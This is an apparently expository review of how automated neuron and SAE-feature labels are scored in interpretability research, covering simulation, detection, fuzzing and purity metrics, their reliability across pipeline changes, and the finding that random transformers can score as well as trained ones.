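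The choice of test excerpts also affects the score in the formula. Suppose a simulator has an r_w of 0.3 and an r_b of 0.9, and that η̂ equals η. If η is 0.3, the score is 0.3 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.35. With excerpts for which η is 0.6, the score rises to 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.52, although the simulator is no more skilful. OpenAI and Transluce mixed top and random excerpts in different proportions, and without η for Transluce's test sets we can't tell which mix gives higher scores.

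Chen found that the choice of excerpts had a large effect on scores. With Jev as the simulator, the same labels for 49 GPT-2 features averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's short snippets and 0.331 on longer passages cut at random positions, with lower scores on the longer passages for 44 of the features. The order of the features changed less, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of scores. Different tests may therefore rank labels in a fairly similar order even when their scores differ.

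Two of the other changes, choosing from 25 candidates and marking tokens in readable text, raised scores in Transluce's own experiments. The larger search probably helped too, because the top excerpts from billions of tokens should be more extreme, and perhaps more alike, than those from OpenAI's 3.8 million. The choice of subject model may have lowered Transluce's scores, since OpenAI's scores dropped as its subject models grew, and Llama 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. But Llama also differs in its design and training, so OpenAI's trend may not apply to it.

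Labelling positive and negative activations separately probably matters less than it seems to. Zhang and Wang explain that OpenAI set negative activations to zero before scaling, so each of its labels, like each of Transluce's, had to predict activations of only one sign. Transluce's second label covers the other sign but doesn't make the first label easier to write.

The human labels allow a rough comparison between the two projects. With the prompted Llama 70B, the person's labels scored 0.34, more than twice OpenAI's average. Transluce's improvements to the explainer can't account for that score, because a person wrote the labels. Unless those labels were far better than GPT-4's, much of the gap between 0.15 and 0.38 must come from differences in the neurons, excerpts and simulator.

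Still, labels have probably improved. GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI's contractors, while Transluce's pipeline did at least as well as an expert chosen for high scores, though it had more attempts. On the same Llama neurons, Transluce's prompt layout gave better labels than OpenAI's. These results support the claim that Transluce improved on parts of the 2023 method, but they don't show that its labels are four times as good, as dividing 0.61 by 0.15 would suggest.

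### Why accuracy doesn't convert into a simulation score

Detection and fuzzing scores are even harder to compare with OpenAI's, because they measure accuracy instead of correlation. Random guessing scores 0.5 on EleutherAI's scale and 0 on OpenAI's. Doubling EleutherAI's score after subtracting 0.5 would make the scales match for random guessing and perfect performance, but not in between.

The simplest possible case shows why. Suppose a feature is either on or off and is on in a fraction *p* of the test items. A scorer says "on" for a fraction *t* of the items where the feature is on and a fraction *f* of those where it is off. The balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, is ½(t + 1 − f). The correlation between the scorer's answers and the truth is

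r = (t − f) √[ p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ], where q = pt + (1 − p)f

The balanced accuracy doesn't depend on *p*, but the correlation does. If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.3, the balanced accuracy is 0.75 whatever *p* is.

| Share of items where the feature is on | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Real simulation also differs from fuzzing because it tests predictions of activation strength on every token. A label can therefore do very well on one test and badly on the other. For example, the label for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation.

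In its 2024 study, EleutherAI averaged each label's detection and fuzzing accuracy and found that this average had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. (Transluce's average matches this figure only by coincidence.) Labels with high accuracy therefore tend to have high simulation scores, but the correlation can't be used to convert one score into the other, because it would still be 0.61 if every simulation score were half as large.

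A line fitted to EleutherAI's data would give poor estimates of simulation scores. With a correlation of 0.61, the typical error would be √(1 − 0.61²), or 79%, of the error from guessing the average simulation score for every label. The line would also apply only to similar features, scorers and excerpts. EleutherAI treated the correlation as a sanity check and didn't consider simulation a ground truth.

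Paulo and colleagues ran simulation on some of their own labels, with Llama 70B as the simulator, and the median score was 0.29. Transluce's labels averaged 0.38 with the same model, but the two tests differed. Paulo and colleagues labelled SAE features and drew their activating excerpts evenly from the whole activation range, while Transluce labelled neurons and used mostly top excerpts. The lower score could therefore reflect a harder test just as easily as worse labels.

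### Comparisons on the same neurons or features

No published study appears to run two complete pipelines on the same neurons or features and grade both sets of labels with the same test. Lee and colleagues compared prompt layouts on a shared set of GPT-2 XL neurons, and Choi and colleagues did the same with Llama neurons, but each changed only part of a pipeline.

The most direct comparison between groups is a study by Li and colleagues at Transluce. They used one simulator to score their own labels and Neuronpedia's for the same features, and the scores were nearly equal. However, their explainer was trained on other Neuronpedia labels and worked from a feature's direction instead of exemplars, so the result is weak evidence of how the 2024 Transluce pipeline would compare with Neuronpedia's prompts.

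Llama 3.1 8B would suit a direct test because EleutherAI and Transluce have both labelled neurons in it, with very different results. A fair comparison would score both groups' labels on the same neurons and excerpts, first with fuzzing and then with simulation. If one group's labels scored higher on both tests, a quirk of its preferred scorer would be unlikely to explain the difference. The excerpts would need to cover both the strongest activations and the rest of the range, because each group has mostly tested its labels on the kind of excerpts its pipeline was designed to describe.

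OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles are another possible test of labels, because their answers are known and a label can be graded without a simulator. Lee and colleagues measured how similar GPT-4's labels were to those answers and got averages of 0.856 for OpenAI's layout and 0.866 for plain text with a list of active tokens. With so few puzzles, that difference is too small to be strong evidence that either format is better. The puzzles would also be an unfair test of Transluce's explainers, because GPT-4o-mini was given them as worked examples, with their answers, when it wrote the labels used to train the later explainers.

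## Independent tests of the labels and of their scores

When a label fails a test, the problem may be the label, the score or the feature itself, which may not follow a pattern that a short phrase could describe. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues found signs of all three problems in 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring labels, which had simulation scores of 0.8 or more. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each label, and on average only 64% of those sentences activated the neuron. They also collected text that did activate it, and the labels covered only 50% of that text. One neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another.

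Such labels can still get excellent simulation scores, because a few random excerpts seldom expose a label that is too broad. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but be labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including it. Among the 300 labels, the accuracy that Jing Huang and colleagues measured had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score. All the scores fell in a narrow range, which weakens any correlation, but choosing a label that scored 0.95 over one that scored 0.80 would apparently not have given a researcher a more accurate label.

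The team also looked for causal effects. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation on "The year after 2023 is" with its activation from a prompt about another year should change the model's answer to match. They found no evidence of such effects. This is partly a problem with studying single neurons, because a model that spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons may not react when one of them changes. A simple classifier using 16 neurons with similar labels predicted where the concept occurred with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons, so the labels helped little in finding the relevant neurons.

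### Neuronpedia's and Transluce's labels on inputs and outputs

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on labels from the open pipelines. They used Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and Transluce's labels for 2,560 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared these with labels that GPT-4o mini wrote without any activating text. For some, it was given only the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses most. For others, it was given the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers strengthened the feature on 32 random prompts.

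In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used a label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's peak activation was higher, on average, on the first five. In the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of texts fitted the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

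| Evidence behind the label | Input test, Llama neurons | Output test, Gemma residual-stream features |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text, one attempt | 85.6% | 49.2% |
| Activating text, Transluce's best of 25 | 89.8% | – |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| Tokens changed by strengthening | 74% | 54.9% |

Transluce's labels scored highest on the input test, about four points above the one-attempt labels. Both sets of labels came from the same activation data, so the gain independently supports writing many candidates and keeping one. The result is also useful because the test did not use Transluce's simulator, which had chosen the labels.

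The test is lenient, however. A neuron's average activation is almost never equal on two sets of sentences, so a useless label would pass about half the time. An SAE feature is usually inactive on all ten sentences if its label is wrong, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues counted ties as failures, so a wrong feature label usually fails. The pass rate of about 57% for Neuronpedia's labels of the Gemma features therefore doesn't show that features are harder to label than neurons. A broad label can also pass easily. "The word stop" would pass for a feature that activates only on "don't stop" if one of the five sentences contained the full phrase.

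The ranking reversed on outputs, where labels written from activating text, including Transluce's, did worse than labels written from the feature's effects. The labels are at fault here, because the feature has an effect that a label based on other evidence can describe. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business competition, but strengthening it made the model write about war. The two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" only when combined.

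The researchers read pairs of labels for 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests. In 41 pairs, the two labels had much the same meaning. In 23, they described different but complementary aspects, and in another 23, the label from promoted tokens was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. A label from activating text is therefore a fair guide to a feature's effect in many cases, but someone who wants to steer a model needs to check that effect.

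Giving the explainer both activating text and promoted tokens worked better than giving it either alone. For the Gemma features, labels based on both passed the input test 67% of the time, ten percentage points more than labels based on activating text alone. Combining the evidence also improved results on the output test. These findings support prompts like those Neuronpedia introduced in June 2025, which use both kinds of evidence, although the labels in the study came from Neuronpedia's older method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, and labels based on vocabulary can't easily describe a feature that tracks something like position in a text.

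Some features had no labels to test because Neuronpedia's sample of text had never activated them. The researchers took 1,850 of these "dead" features from Gemma 2 2B and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, built from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. In most successes, the prompt was just the beginning-of-text marker followed by one token. The result shows that a feature can lack a label because the sample didn't contain the text that activates it, but it doesn't show that these features matter in normal use, since ordinary text is seldom that short.

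### Features that stay silent when they should respond

Rewriting a label helps only if the feature follows some pattern. In their review of labelling failures, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe work by Tian and colleagues on sensitivity, which is roughly how reliably a feature activates on the kind of text it seems to respond to. Tian and colleagues found that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. For example, "bread" looks like an excellent label for a feature that activates only on text about bread, but the feature might still fail to activate on most text about bread.

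When a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label, the fault is in the feature, at least if nothing distinguishes the text it misses from the text it catches. Detection and fuzzing can easily miss this problem because both take their positive examples from text that activates the feature. Text that fits the label without activating the feature appears only if the negative examples happen to include it. The sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote for OpenAI's labels did test for this, and about a third of them failed to activate the neuron. Someone who uses a feature as a detector, say to find conversations about weapons, will miss cases if the feature has poor sensitivity, even if the label reads well.

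Puri, Jain and colleagues approached the problem from another side in *FADE: Why bad descriptions happen to good features* (2025). As *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* summarises their results, a label may misrepresent what a feature does, and some scoring procedures reward misleading labels. One of FADE's measures, called purity, asks whether a feature's strongest activations belong only to the concept in its label. A language model rates how clearly each of many excerpts expresses the concept, without seeing the activations. The pipeline then ranks the excerpts by the feature's activation and computes the average precision:

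AP = average of (fitting excerpts so far / rank) over the ranks of all fitting excerpts

If two of four excerpts fit the label and they rank first and third, the purity score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. It would be 1 if they ranked first and second. Low purity means text unrelated to the label activates the feature strongly. The label may be too narrow, or the feature may be polysemantic, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

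FADE also found lower scores for SAEs with larger dictionaries, whereas Paulo and colleagues had found higher ones. The results could both be right, because the two studies used different measures and set-ups. But they support opposite choices for anyone using published scores to pick a dictionary size.

### Scoring the same feature twice

Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich studied such disagreements directly in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They asked whether a feature keeps its score when someone changes a detail of the pipeline that ought not to matter. Their subject models were Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual one. They scored roughly 250 features in most experiments, with Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, and changed four things one at a time:

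- the collection of text, from the Pile to general web pages, Wikipedia or computer code
- the draw of exemplars, by taking ten at random from a feature's top 100 excerpts, five times over, and writing a new label each time
- the explainer, from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o-mini
- the wording of the label, through three paraphrases with the same meaning

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

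ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The between-feature variance measures how much features differ in their usual scores, and the within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score moves when the pipeline changes. If the between-feature variance is 0.03 and the within-feature variance is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the variation reflects lasting differences between features. The team followed a convention that treats an ICC below 0.5 as poor and one above 0.75 as good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for different features.

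The table gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of exemplars | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

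Simulation scores had almost no reliability when new exemplars were drawn. Detection scores were the most stable overall, but they were reliable only when the explainer or the wording changed. Fuzzing scores had poor reliability under every change tested, even when the label was reworded without changing its meaning. Some of the fuzzing values are very uncertain, such as the 0.30 for a change of explainer (95% interval −0.13 to 0.65).

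The draw can change a feature's simulation score even when the label barely changes. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical labels, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the excerpts in the test. They also warn that checking whether repeated labels are similar, though an easy test of stability, doesn't show whether the scores are stable.

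The average scores for each draw suggest that part of this instability isn't random.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The averages differ between draws by up to about 0.6 for simulation, and they rise and fall together in two unrelated models. If each feature had its own independent draw, luck would mostly cancel out over a couple of hundred features, and the averages would differ by a few hundredths. Each draw must therefore have had something in common across all the features, perhaps because the program used the same random seed throughout and so picked the same places in every feature's ranked list. The ICC for draws counts a shift that affects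 all features equally as unreliability, although such a shift wouldn't change which features look best.

But the ranking changed as well. The researchers compared the ten top-scoring features from one run with the ten from another, using the number of shared features divided by the number in either list. They then divided the result by its expected value for lists chosen at random:

lift = J / [k / (2N − k)]

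J is the observed overlap, k is the length of the lists and N is the number of features. Chance would give a lift of 1. For simulation scores from different draws, the lift was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the top ten from one draw didn't help predict the top ten from the next. A shift common to all the scores can't produce that result.

Rewording the labels did much less harm. On Pythia, the lift for detection was 42.9, or nine shared features out of ten. Simulation kept seven and fuzzing kept three. When the explainer changed, however, detection kept only one, despite its good ICC of 0.75. This may be because of ties. Detection used ten activating and ten other excerpts, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, and many features near the top will have the same score.

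It is uncertain how far the simulation result applies elsewhere. The paper describes a correlation over tokens, but with the prompt it prints, the scorer would give only one number per text. If the team used that prompt, each score is based on far fewer numbers than OpenAI's or Transluce's, which alone would make it less stable. Transluce's own check also suggests that its pipeline is more reliable, since the scores of winning labels differed by only 0.04 on average between two sets of excerpts. However, that check was less demanding because it kept the label fixed and compared averages.

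### Text collections and SAE designs

Low reliability across text collections is harder to interpret. A feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on Wikipedia may respond to something that Wikipedia rarely contains, and the difference in scores would then reflect a property of the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that this can't explain the gap between the Pile and C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. Both are general text, yet the ten features with the highest simulation scores on each overlapped no more than chance would predict.

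The explainer's label for feature 63,699 in Apertus changed with the collection the excerpts came from: headings and titles for the Pile, physical properties of objects for C4, the attribution of statements for Wikipedia, and assembly language for code collections. The four labels have nothing obvious in common, but their simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. Van der Ben and colleagues count this as a stable feature, but it may be that each label described the top excerpts of its own collection well enough to score well and that none of them describes the feature.

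The team also scored three SAE designs with everything else held fixed, because researchers often use these scores to decide which design is more interpretable. On Pythia, the largest difference between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same two designs differed by 0.01 on fuzzing. Of the variation in Pythia simulation scores due to pipeline choices and SAE design, the draw accounted for about half (50% in the detailed results, 59% in the main text) and the SAE's design for a few per cent. A small lead for a new design, measured with one draw from one collection, is therefore weak evidence that its features are better.

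Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and distrusting any score with an ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2. Repetition can also repair some of the damage. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *m* draws, if R is the reliability of one:

R_m = mR / [1 + (m − 1)R]

Averaging over five draws would raise R for fuzzing on Pythia from 0.35 to 0.73 and for detection from 0.18 to 0.52. Simulation would gain nothing, because its R is about zero. The average also describes how well the pipeline does on a feature across five different labels, so someone who publishes one of those labels still won't know whether that label is good.

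### Why fuzzing can agree with people and still be unreliable

EleutherAI had found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than any other score, with a correlation of 0.69 over 81 labels. That correlation and the low ICCs measure different things. The correlation means that, in one run, the labels people preferred tended to get higher fuzzing scores. It accounts for slightly less than half of the variation, so there could still be large errors on single labels. The ICC measures whether a feature would get a similar score in another run. The raters judged one label per feature in one wording, so fuzzing could match their ratings across the group even if a new draw or a paraphrase would have changed many individual scores.

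Random error in a score weakens its correlation with other measures, so its correlation with an independent measure can be no higher than roughly the square root of its reliability. The best ICC for fuzzing in the table is 0.35, which limits the correlation to about 0.59. Unless the raters and the scorer made the same errors, EleutherAI's fuzzing scores must have been more reliable than the ones from Zürich.

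The small size of the test is a plausible reason. The fuzzing scores that van der Ben and colleagues report for individual features are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 judgements per feature. If the scorer is right 75% of the time on a feature, a score based on 20 judgements has a standard error of about 0.10. With 200 excerpts, the number EleutherAI used for detection in its main experiments, the standard error would be about 0.03.

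The Zürich scores were also bunched together, with fuzzing averages between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.50 expected from random guessing. EleutherAI's medians were around 0.76. If nearly every feature scores about 0.55, the features differ so little that the ICC will be low even if the errors are of ordinary size. The study is good evidence against fuzzing with small tests. It doesn't show how stable fuzzing is at EleutherAI's settings, and that stability can't be assumed until someone repeats the draws there.

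### High scores for a model that has learned nothing

Even a perfectly reliable score may not measure what researchers want to know. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on models with random weights and labelled the features with EleutherAI's method. Such a model can't have learned any concepts, so if its features score as well as a trained model's, a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the model learned.

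They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several random versions. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. As a control, they also gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so nothing in the activations could consistently correspond to the text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each SAE.

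In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that label scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. The overlap therefore seems to grow with model size.

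The labels for the random models may have been accurate. A random network still turns the same token into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "stop". The label "the word stop" is then accurate, and its high score is justified. But the score is not evidence that the feature came from training the network.

To see whether the features differed in kind, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

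H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the feature's total activation in its top excerpts that falls on token *v*. A feature active on only one token has an entropy H of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. The label scores had not reflected this difference between trained and random models.

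Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. A polysemantic feature active on eight unrelated words has the same entropy as one active on eight words for anger. But entropy can be computed without a language model, and it helps identify SAEs that score well mainly because they contain many single-token features.

The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, according to the reference list of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The later title identifies the metrics as the problem, though the text allows that SAEs may be describing a simple computation that random networks do perform. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since any one concept appears in little of the text, and that a random network preserves or even adds to this structure. They contrast this with chess, where other researchers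 found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare in chess games, so the input alone may not provide the sparsity.

Later work also raises doubts about other measures of SAE quality. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed SAEs can do well on reconstruction error and sparsity while detecting only a small subset of the true features. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running a random model alongside the trained one. For a large set of SAEs, that would mean paying for a second round of training and labelling, though labelling a sample of 100 features per layer, as in their study, would cost far less than labelling every feature in both models.
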